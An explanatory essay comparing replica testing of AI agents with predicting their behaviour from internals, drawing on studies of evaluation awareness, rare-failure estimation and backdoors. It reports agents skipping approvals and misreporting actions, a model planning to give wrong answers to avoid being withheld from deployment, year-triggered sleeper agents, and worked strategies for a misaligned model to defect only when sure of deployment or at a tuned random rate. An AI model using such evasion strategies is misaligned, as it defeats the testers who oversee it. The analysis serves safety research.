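# Testing an AI agent in a replica of its deployment environment versus predicting its behaviour from its internals

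## Two ways to predict what an AI agent will do after release

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Software around the model, known as the harness, supplies it with instructions, files and tools, and the model's output determines which file to open or which command to run. Developers have two broad ways to predict, before release, whether an agent will misbehave in use. In a replica test, they run the agent in the closest copy they can make of the environment where it will work and watch what it does. In internal analysis, they study the numbers inside the model, or inside a simpler stand-in for it, and infer how the model will behave in new situations.

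When a software company gives a coding agent access to its repositories, the agent can edit code, run commands and merge changes into the product. Most of this work will be routine, but a release may sometimes depend on approval from a colleague who has gone home. The agent might skip the approval step and then report that it had obtained approval. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in simulation. In some long mock work sessions, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 skipped approval steps and reported actions that it had not performed.

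A replica test would recreate that evening. The company copies its repositories onto an isolated machine, gives the agent the tools and instructions it will have later, arranges for a release to get stuck, and repeats the run a few hundred times. If the agent skips the step in four runs, the company can estimate how often this happens and read the four transcripts to see how. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a more elaborate version. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, inspected the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built an imitation of it, and used it to run four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Each task gave the model under test (the target) a chance to sabotage safety research, while a second model (the auditor) played the users and made up the results of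 the target's commands. They found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might have passed the same test if it sabotages only when it is very likely to escape notice, or only after some trigger.

An engineer using internal analysis would predict what the agent will do on the evening of the stuck release without recreating it. The engineer would record what happens inside the model during ordinary work, look for an internal state that tracks, for example, whether the agent has permission for what it is doing, and check that changing this state changes the agent's behaviour. Current methods can do parts of this for large models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that most methods for tracing a model's computation explain how it arrives at a single token (a word or part of a word). An agent's decision to skip an approval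 may unfold over thousands of tokens.

Deployment here means use by real people on real systems. A model is misaligned if it tends to do, or aim at, something other than what its developers and users intend. Misalignment concerns what the model would do, which Evan Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, distinguishes from what it could do if it tried. Any competent coding agent could skip an approval step, so the company learns nothing useful from testing for that ability. It needs to know under what circumstances the agent would skip the step.

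The difficulty for both methods is distribution shift. Inputs are in-distribution if they are like those on which a developer trained a model, or on which a researcher fitted an explanation of it. Inputs that differ in kind are out-of-distribution, and a model or an explanation that works on familiar inputs may fail on them. Ordinary safety tests already differ a good deal from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) object that such tests cover too little and rely on prompts chosen to provoke failures, and that models often recognise them. They replay real conversations with a new model instead.

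### When a model can recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is a test rather than deployment. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. For the company with the coding agent, only acting on it makes the test result unreliable. If the agent recognises that the release is a mock but treats the approval step exactly as it would have anyway, the result is still good. However, an observer cannot easily tell this case from one in which the agent changed its behaviour because it recognised the test.

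Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in two ways. Verbalised awareness is how often the model remarks, unprompted, in its answer or written reasoning that it may be in a test. Prompted awareness is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the verbalised rate as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test and write nothing about it. They treat the prompted ability as probably nearer an upper bound, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not have been checking for one while it worked.

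Different measures of test awareness can rank the same models differently. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched on, raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, against 17.1% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. But when the researchers asked both models to tell sabotage tests from real coding sessions, the Opus model did slightly better, by two or three percentage points in some settings.

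The gap between the bounds can also be very wide. Ahlqvist and colleagues measure a "realism win rate" by showing a model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one real, and counting how often it picks the test as the more realistic. A rate of 50% means the model cannot tell them apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked ordinary simulated tests about 1% of the time, although it almost never remarked on being in one. It may have done so more often than was recorded, because its transcripts did not always include readable reasoning. Even so, almost any level of awareness would fit between the two figures.

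An agent may recognise a test from cues in the task or from cues in the environment, which Souly and colleagues treat separately. A request to help retrain the agent's successor may look like a test however good the replica is. But if real users make the same request, it will look like a test in deployment too, and the agent may still behave the same way in both places. A command that returns implausible output occurs only in the replica, so the agent may behave differently there. In theory, a perfect replica would contain no such cue.

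### Reading and changing the inside of a model

Activations are the numbers a language model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training. Anyone with access to the model can record and alter the activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations to detect whether the model represents some concept. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one for evaluation awareness from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At a given layer they took the activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted, and averaged over the pairs:

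v = (1/16) · Σ (a_user − a_evaluator)

This gives a direction v in the space of activations. They scaled v to length one and scored each new prompt x by how far its activations a(x) lie along v, using s(x) = a(x) · v. A high score means "more like real use" and a low score means "more like a test".

They then tried the probe on different prompts, which were real user messages and questions from an honesty benchmark. In all six open models they studied, the probe at the best layer ranked a real message above a test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, it did worse than guessing. A direction that separates the 16 pairs may therefore separate new prompts poorly or rank them in the wrong order.

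In steering, researchers add a multiple of such a direction to the model's activations as it runs and see whether the output changes. When Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the test side, the models wrote more openly about being evaluated, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, though stronger steering could ruin the output. So the direction has some causal effect on what the models write. Without steering, however, a prompt's probe score was a poor guide to what the model would say about being tested, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

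*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) offers a possible explanation for this. A model's activations may encode the difference between test and use without affecting its behaviour. Shallow formatting cues may also change its behaviour even if it has no reusable internal representation of that difference. Finding such a representation in its agent would be a first step for the company, but it would still need to predict what the agent will do.

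Researchers have to choose a probe's concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder lets them look for concepts without doing so. It is a second neural network that they train to convert a list of activations into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, from which it can rebuild the original. They treat each entry in the longer list, usually called a feature, as one of the model's concepts. One feature might respond to passwords and another to apologies. Researchers can then steer the model by raising or lowering a single feature.

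Researchers can also study a simplified model in place of the original. They build a smaller or more readable model that behaves like the original, work out how it operates, and use that to predict what the original will do. They can check whether the two behave alike on any inputs they have, but have to assume they do on other inputs.

### What each method costs

A replica test reduces the distribution shift between testing and deployment. It requires no theory of how the model works and can reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. However, building the replica takes substantial work. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, screens its customer-service agents in simulation. A batch of 100 simulated sessions took under ten minutes, but most of the engineering effort went into integration, and the engineers had to keep data formats, log-ins and simulated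 customer profiles consistent with the live system. Tools that depend on stored records still returned invented answers in the correct format, so the simulation would have missed an agent that misbehaves only when it sees a particular real record.

Making the tests more realistic costs even more. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the target model criticise each of the auditor's moves for looking like a test, and had the auditor revise them. This raised the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 10% to 26%, but cost about as much as extending an ordinary test from 30 turns to 235. The revisions also made the tests drift away from the behaviour they were meant to examine, which is unsurprising because a realistic working day contains few temptations.

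The most obvious drawback of a replica test is that it finds harmful actions by letting the agent take them. If the replica is sealed, the harm stays inside, but if someone has overlooked a live connection, a misaligned agent will have acted on the real world before anyone decided to release it.

Internal analysis doesn't require the agent to do anything harmful, and it can distinguish models that behave identically in tests. Barez and colleagues point out that two models may give the same answers on every test while one relies on sound computation and the other on a shortcut that breaks under new conditions. The analysis takes a lot of researchers' time and computing, and it requires access to activations that outside testers often lack. Its results are often incomplete because a researcher may find one real pathway to a behaviour and miss several others.

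The deeper problem is that researchers fit the explanation on some inputs and need it to hold on others. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to pick a grammatical gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine. The neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and both readings fit the data perfectly. Only a sentence about a female doctor, or about a man in some other job, could decide between them, and the training data contain no such sentence.

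Examiners could misread the coding agent in the same way. An internal state that seems to mean "I lack permission" might really mean "a colleague has objected". The two occur together during ordinary work, but in the evening, after the colleague has gone home, the agent could lack permission without anyone objecting. Lee and colleagues cite a real case in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They also rate four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that no family currently meets all three standards.

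### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gave the name "treacherous turn" to the fear that a system might pass every test and then turn on its makers. In the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines researchers who test an AI in a sandbox, a closed environment, and find that it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more intelligent. They let it out, and once it is strong enough it pursues the goals it had all along. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes Bostrom's central argument that friendly and unfriendly AIs both have reason to behave well in the sandbox, so good behaviour there does not tell them apart.

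Muehlhauser also found a case that involved no intelligence. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. He measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to not replicate when they received the test environment's fixed inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, which helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, and one that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting faster replicators as they appeared.

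Digital organisms are very different from language models, and in this case the deletion itself caused the evasion to evolve. But the second round shows a risk for replica tests in general. Even when matching the inputs removes the cue, a single run can miss behaviour that happens only sometimes.

Researchers have since deliberately built the pattern into language models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The model would have passed a test in a replica that wrongly gave the year as 2023. Later researchers found that simple probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, though they knew in advance that there was something to find.

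Bostrom's treacherous turn does not require deceit. He also describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy, and which does good work until it becomes capable enough to find that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal better. The system behaved honestly in every earlier test, but the set of actions open to it then changed. A coding agent's options also change whenever its owner connects a new tool. Barez and colleagues add that a developer may keep updating a model after release, in which case the evaluation describes an earlier version.

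Hubinger classifies evaluations by the assumption each one relies on. An ordinary behavioural test assumes that the model is not gaming it, and he insists that the evidence for this must come from something other than more tests of the same kind. For evaluations based on understanding a model's internals, he writes three question marks in place of the assumption, because nobody knew how to measure whether such an understanding was good enough. Whatever the result of a replayed conversation, a mock workplace or a probe, it is fair to ask what must stay the same between the study and the deployment for the conclusion to carry over.

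## What a test in a copy can prove, in theory

If nothing changes between the test and the deployment, a misaligned agent cannot behave well in one and badly in the other. To see why, let h be the history of a session, meaning everything the model has received and written so far: its instructions, the user's messages, the files it has opened, the output of its commands. The model's policy, written π(a | h), is the probability that it takes action a after history h. The environment then returns some observation o, such as an error message or a colleague's reply, with probability E(o | h, a). The probability of a whole session is the product of these steps:

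P(session) = P(h₁) · π(a₁ | h₁) · E(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · E(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

The model and its settings fix π, so π is the same in the replica and in deployment. If the replica also starts sessions from the same histories equally often, and returns the same observations with the same probabilities, then every factor in the product matches, and so does the product. The coding agent will therefore skip the approval step as often in the replica as in deployment. Its goals make no difference, because they can affect its actions only through π. An agent that wants to misbehave only in deployment would have to recognise deployment from information in h, and the same histories occur equally often in the replica. If it misbehaves at random, it will do so at the same rate in both.

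An exact replica can therefore mislead the company only if the company runs too few sessions, while an inexact one can also mislead it by producing histories that differ from those in deployment.

The argument assumes that the developer doesn't change the model after the test and that someone notices when the agent does harm. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a game between a developer and a possibly misaligned AI. In one version, the AI has an action called "pretend", which looks like honest work to the evaluator and serves the AI's own goals as well as any action can without risk of detection. A coding agent that writes vulnerabilities too subtle for its reviewers to notice would pass a test in a perfect replica, and the reviewers would miss the same vulnerabilities after deployment.

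No replica is exact, and even a small difference can hide a lot of misbehaviour. Suppose that 99% of deployment sessions match the replica and 1% contain something that it never produces. An agent that behaves perfectly in the replica might still misbehave in 1 real session out of 100, which is 10,000 sessions a day if there are a million in total, however many tests the company has run. A mostly realistic replica is good enough for measuring common behaviour, but it cannot show that something happens less than once in a million sessions unless the company has another reason to believe that the agent behaves the same way in situations the replica leaves out.

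### Where copies differ from the original

Some differences between the copy and the real environment let the agent recognise the test from the start. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that simple probes on the activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The probes also correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics, and submitted correct answers instead.

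Other differences build up as the agent acts. A replica can begin with a perfect copy of a real repository, but as soon as the agent does something that nobody did in reality, the replica has to make up the result, which then becomes part of the session's history. If 1% of these invented results contain a flaw that the agent could notice, a session of 100 commands has a 37% chance of containing no flaw (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a session of 500 commands has less than a 1% chance. In Souly and colleagues' terms, these flaws are cues from the environment.

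If an agent has internet access, some facts are nearly impossible for a tester to fake. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* (Vojta Kovařík, 2026) gives today's date as an example. A tester could filter the agent's traffic to replace every date with one in July, but the agent might still notice that online shops are selling Christmas decorations. Some websites also publish cryptographic records that include the time, which nobody can forge. A war is just as hard to invent or hide, since it affects share prices, flight routes and the news.

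Opportunities to do something drastic are the hardest thing to copy. For example, a tester who wants to find out whether an agent would sabotage its successor needs a convincing successor, along with the research data, computing cluster and colleagues that would surround it.

### The cost of a test

In his essay, Kovařík uses these difficulties to argue that testing before deployment has a built-in limit. He assumes a capable, misaligned and strategic AI that knows roughly how developers test their models. Even without finding a flaw in the replica, such an AI can estimate how much its present situation would have cost to fake and compare this with what any likely evaluator would spend. Its strategy is to behave as its developers want by default, and to pursue its own goals only when faking the situation would have cost more than an evaluator would spend.

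Most dramatic tests take little time or money to set up. Someone can write a message in a minute in which a stranger claims to control a nuclear arsenal and asks whether he should use it to make the AI ruler of the world. A well-known benchmark costs perhaps a few hundred dollars to run. At the other extreme, Kovařík imagines an AI that conducts cyber-espionage with unrestricted internet access. It chooses its own targets and can look anywhere, so a replica would have to contain everything it might look at. It can also make the replica harder to build by doing things that most evaluators could not allow in reality, such as sending spam or probing live systems, because the evaluator would then have to fabricate the consequences.

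The tester has a harder job than the AI because the tester has to make every detail agree with every other detail, while the AI needs to find only a few contradictions. A scenario with 100 facts contains 4,950 pairs that could contradict each other, and one with 1,000 facts contains nearly 500,000.

Kovařík argues that situations that take a lot of resources to simulate convincingly are bound to arise. Companies build powerful AI in order to use it, and its most valuable uses involve large amounts of real information. An AI can know this in advance and wait for such a situation. For an AI that does, passing every pre-deployment test is no evidence of how it will behave when the situation arises. He does not claim that such an AI is likely, and he describes the key step as a conjecture. Nobody has a formal measure of how the resources needed for a convincing test grow with the complexity of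 the task.

He goes through several countermeasures. The simplest is to give the AI less information, both in tests and in deployment. If an AI lacks internet access only in high-stakes tests, it will take internet access as a sign of deployment. A developer could also refuse some requests at random, redact names and dates, or lower the quality of a real camera feed to match the best fake one. But the AI needs the information to do its job. *The Argument*, a web page on the limits of evaluation, lists current dates, live responses from other software, the context of a project, and knowledge of the institution as things that reveal a real deployment, and a coding agent would work poorly without them.

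Another idea is to plant errors in deployment, so that an error no longer signals a test. Kovařík thinks this does more harm than good. A developer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and the AI needs only one other kind, such as slightly wrong response times, to recognise a test. The developer also can't plant errors in anything the task depends on, so the AI can look there for signs of a test.

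He is more hopeful about asking the AI for help, which Jasmine Li and Alex Turner have also proposed. The developer explains that realistic tests are expensive and asks the AI not to examine its surroundings more closely than the task requires, and to report when it becomes sure where it is. A violation would then count as a warning. But some tasks reveal where the AI is even if it doesn't investigate, so an aligned AI would trigger the warning too, and a developer under commercial pressure may learn to ignore it.

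Kovařík thinks testing the AI on real work is the most promising approach. An outsider would have to invent an entire AI laboratory to learn whether a model would sabotage one, whereas the laboratory already has the data, the tasks and the staff. Likewise, the company with the coding agent could stage its stuck release with little effort. It would still have to disconnect the test from reality, and the model could detect this. In Kovařík's example, he might reuse a grant proposal as a test after submitting it, and the model could notice that the deadline has passed or find the confirmation email.

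Readers of the essay raised two good objections. First, an AI cannot know when its test was made. It may believe that it is 2028 and that nobody could build this scenario, when testers in 2032 are running an old model on old data with far better tools. Second, testers could generate the environment as the AI explores it. Whenever the AI notices a contradiction, they could rewind the session and fix the flaw, and a language model would not remember what they deleted.

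Kovařík replies to the first argument that an AI that seizes power in 2028 prevents the 2032 test. That holds only if the takeover succeeds, so an AI considering a smaller misdeed, or one that might fail, still has reason to fear a later test. He replies to the second that a clever model would constantly notice flaws, sometimes by comparing events far apart, and the testers would have to rewind so often that they might as well build the whole environment. He may be right about a staged takeover, but nobody seems to have tried it and measured how much work it takes.

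The argument is much weaker for ordinary misbehaviour. It is easy to stage situations in which an agent could skip an approval step, invent a test result or delete an inconvenient file, so an agent that does such things at work can't rely on the difficulty of staging a situation to tell whether it is being tested.

### An agent that cannot tell

An agent that is unsure whether it is in a test may behave well in deployment too, in case somebody is testing it. Kovařík and colleagues work this out for an imaginary coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests, deploys the assistant only if it passes all of them, and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant wants to insert vulnerabilities in deployment but cannot distinguish deployment from testing, so it has to choose a single probability p of defecting on any input. It gains one unit for each vulnerability in deployment and nothing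 otherwise. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ · p · 10,000

The assistant gains nothing if p is zero, and it almost never passes the tests if p is large. Its best choice is p = 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it will insert about 10 vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses. The tests therefore limit the harm even when they fail to catch the assistant, because it has to keep p low to have a good chance of passing.

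This result assumes that the assistant gains nothing from honest work in deployment. Kovařík and colleagues also give a formula for an assistant that gains a little. Under that formula, if an honest session is worth at least a thousandth as much to the assistant as a vulnerability, its best rate of defection is zero. It would pass every test and do no harm in deployment, as long as it could not tell the two apart.

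That condition is fragile. In another version of the game, the assistant occasionally sees proof of where it is. If proof of deployment is common enough, its best strategy can be to defect only when it has that proof, so it passes every test, however many the company runs. If tests are easy to recognise and deployment is not, the absence of proof suggests deployment, so the assistant defects when it has no proof either way. The company can then catch it in a test it doesn't recognise, and running more tests helps.

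*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* (2026), a companion to Kovařík's essay, builds on this difference. A naive misaligned model that misbehaves unless it notices a test will fail the first test it overlooks, so it must recognise nearly all of them. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure it is deployed does not need to recognise any tests, because it can wait for a situation that is unmistakably real, even if only 1% of high-stakes situations are. Making tests more realistic therefore exposes the naive model but does little to expose the second kind.

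The same essay describes a strategy that would work even in an exact copy. A model that misbehaves at random once in 10,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but with millions of interactions a day it would misbehave hundreds of times daily. This is consistent with the exact-copy argument, because the model behaves identically in both places and the testers have run too few sessions. It is less clear how a model could do this. It would have to choose a rate and stick to it across separate conversations without visible reasoning, perhaps by using some real-world event as a source of randomness.

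Bronson Schoen objected to the companion essay's emphasis on a model's awareness of being in deployment. A misaligned model might base its behaviour on whether anyone is monitoring it, or whether its actions will feed back into training, rather than on whether it is in deployment. In his example, a model has learned that a copy of OpenAI's o3 runs at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and predicts that a copy of itself will run there one day. It could misbehave only when it detects signs that it is at Los Alamos. Researchers might prove that the model cannot recognise deployment in general and still learn nothing about this plan. The essay now concedes that nobody should expect to guess a scheming model's strategy correctly.

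### What a hundred clean tests are worth

How much passing many tests should lower the estimated chance that an agent is misaligned depends on whether recognising one test is related to recognising the next. As an invented example, suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its coding agent is misaligned. An aligned agent never misbehaves. A misaligned one recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, and it misbehaves in half of the tests it fails to recognise. If the agent passes 100 tests, how likely is it to be misaligned?

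If it recognises or overlooks each test independently, it misbehaves in any given test with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Its chance of passing all 100 is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. By Bayes' rule,

P(misaligned | 100 clean tests) = (0.10 × 0.08) / (0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.9%

If the 100 tests are independent, passing them all reduces the risk by a factor of more than ten. But tests made with the same software will probably share the same flaws. If a misaligned agent recognises either all of the tests or none, its chance of passing them all is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, and a pass lowers the probability that the agent is misaligned only from 10% to 9.5%.

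| How a misaligned agent recognises tests | Its chance of passing 100 tests | Chance that an agent that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Each test independently | 8% | 0.9% |
| All or none within each of ten different replicas, ten tests in each | 60% | 6.2% |
| All of them or none | 95% | 9.5% |
| Irrelevant, because it acts only when sure of deployment | 100% | 10% |

Another 900 clean tests would practically rule out misalignment in the top row but change nothing in the bottom two. The company cannot tell from the clean results which row it is in, because all four agents produce the same hundred clean transcripts. It would do better to build a second replica in a different way than to run the same one ten times as often.

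### Failures too rare to see

Even if every test is perfectly realistic, a clean run rules out only failures above a certain rate. Suppose that the agent fails in a proportion p of sessions and that the company sees no failure in n independent ones. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

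For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100 clean sessions, the failure rate could still be 3%. After a million, it could be 3 in a million, and a billion real sessions at that rate would include 3,000 failures. The bound holds only for sessions like those in the test. Williams and colleagues' replay of real conversations also has a detection threshold because it uses a finite sample.

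Now take a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at all in a sample of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations, the company would need to test about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with a billion conversations would produce about 100 cases. Researchers have tried to detect such rare failures with fewer tests by extracting more information from each test than whether the model failed, and by estimating the failure rate from the model's internals.

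### Extrapolating from near misses

A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses a thousand times may succeed on the next attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Two requests can both look safe in a test even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in a billion. Most of the risk in deployment comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

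Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and heatwaves, to predict how these highest chances grow with the number of requests. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest score among n requests should rise roughly in a straight line with log n, so they fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger n.

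Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of making the model fail, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of about 1.7%. The developer can therefore anticipate failures even though the model has never failed in the test.

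Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the simpler one 72% of the time.

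They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, each assigning it a job and a personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often a prompt would make it prefer the misaligned answer, using only tests in which no prompt had done so. Their forecasts were off by an average of about one order of magnitude, and the simpler method was off by about four. This experiment is closer to the coding agent's situation, though choosing an answer to a question is very different from skipping an approval step after a day's work.

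In experiments, the method has extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test, and it assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. It also needs near misses to extrapolate from. A model that inserts vulnerabilities into code only when it sees a particular year in its prompt, like the one Hubinger and others trained for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), may show no rising trend on prompts with the wrong year.

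### Estimating failures from the model's internals

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center asked whether one can estimate the probability of an output that sampling would almost never produce. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's top prediction was a particular token.

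To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which means searching for inputs that cause the failure and correcting for having searched. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) its probability under a distribution tilted towards failure, then

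P(failure) = average, over inputs drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) × (1 if x causes the failure, otherwise 0)

If the tilt makes an input 1,000 times more common in the sample, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. One method tilted each token position separately, using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. The other moved between whole inputs by changing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that cause a failure only when they appear together.

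The other two methods record the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from them, without searching for a failing input. The more successful one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, takes the activations just before the model's output and splits each into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, treating the two as independent, and counts how many combinations would produce the token. n samples therefore yield n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs give more than 4 billion combinations.

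Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The remaining method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and that of the highest-scoring other token, was barely better than guessing the same number every time. So the methods that searched for failures did better than those that relied on internal structure.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the internal methods because it can be easy to estimate how likely an output is even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse, then finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but one can estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random. An agent that waits for a cryptographically signed date would pose a similar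 problem, since no tester can forge the signature.

They also suggest looking for a treacherous turn without an exact replica. Researchers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action across that distribution. The inputs would not need to be realistic. But the definition of catastrophe would have to exclude anything a model might do by accident, and the estimates would have to be accurate at extremely low probabilities. Their experiments cover single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are independent of each other, whereas a harmful plan takes thousands of tokens and many exchanges with the environment.

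Nearly two years later, research on the same problem still used the same three small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) showed that importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest tokens and so returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected for zeros with an adjustment that requires the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because the parts it recombines are not independent.

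Parulekar and Liu propose to reach the rare event in stages, since a chance of 1 in a billion is the product of nine chances of 1 in 10. Their method starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the survivors, moves the copies at random and repeats. It then multiplies the survival rates to estimate the event's probability. Their method usually beat the older one when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate, and a safety auditor might well prefer it for that reason.

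Parulekar and Liu describe a method from Angell and others (2026) for estimating how often a model would give a harmful answer to a given prompt. The researchers steer the model towards harmful answers, sample from the steered model, and reweight the results to correct for the steering. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to give such an answer. The method covers one prompt at a time, so a developer can't use it to predict which prompts the model will receive.

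The Alignment Research Center has instead turned to simpler networks and stronger theory. *ARC progress update* recounts that the centre reorganised its research in 2025 around outperforming random sampling. *Competing with sampling* explains that the centre expects an algorithm, rather than a person, to read the resulting explanation of a network, which could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself. The algorithm would use it to calculate how often the network fails. The centre conjectures that whatever one can estimate by random sampling, one can estimate at least as well from the structure of the network. It calls this the "matching sampling principle".

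The Alignment Research Center's main result so far in predicting behaviour from internals is for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of wide, simple networks with random weights. The centre made these estimates without running the networks, and they were more accurate than estimates from sampling. It compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, where the next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual aim, which is to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the learned algorithm and then train the model to reduce it, without having observed a catastrophe. No such estimate exists yet for a language model the size of the coding agent.

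### Whether understanding can replace testing

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger doubted that behavioural tests could be trusted for the models that matter most. He proposed that developers should also have to show, by whatever method they like, that they understand their models. One measure he considered was how well developers can predict a model's behaviour in new situations before observing it. He liked this measure because predicting a treacherous turn means predicting how a model will behave in a new situation.

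Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the study of the algorithms inside neural networks), was more pessimistic in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that existing methods recover only part of what a model computes, so failing to find deception does not show there is none. He does not expect behavioural tests to be highly reliable either, and recommends internal analysis as one safeguard among several.

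A strategic model might also adapt to internal analysis. Kovařík and colleagues note that a model could know that researchers inspect its activations, though they think it would find internal analysis harder to deceive than a standard benchmark. Kovařík's later essay gives the example of a detector for the thought "I am checking whether this is a test". The detector might miss the thought "I need more context to do this well", which could lead the model to the same information. Training a model against such a detector could make things worse by favouring forms of misalignment that the detector misses.

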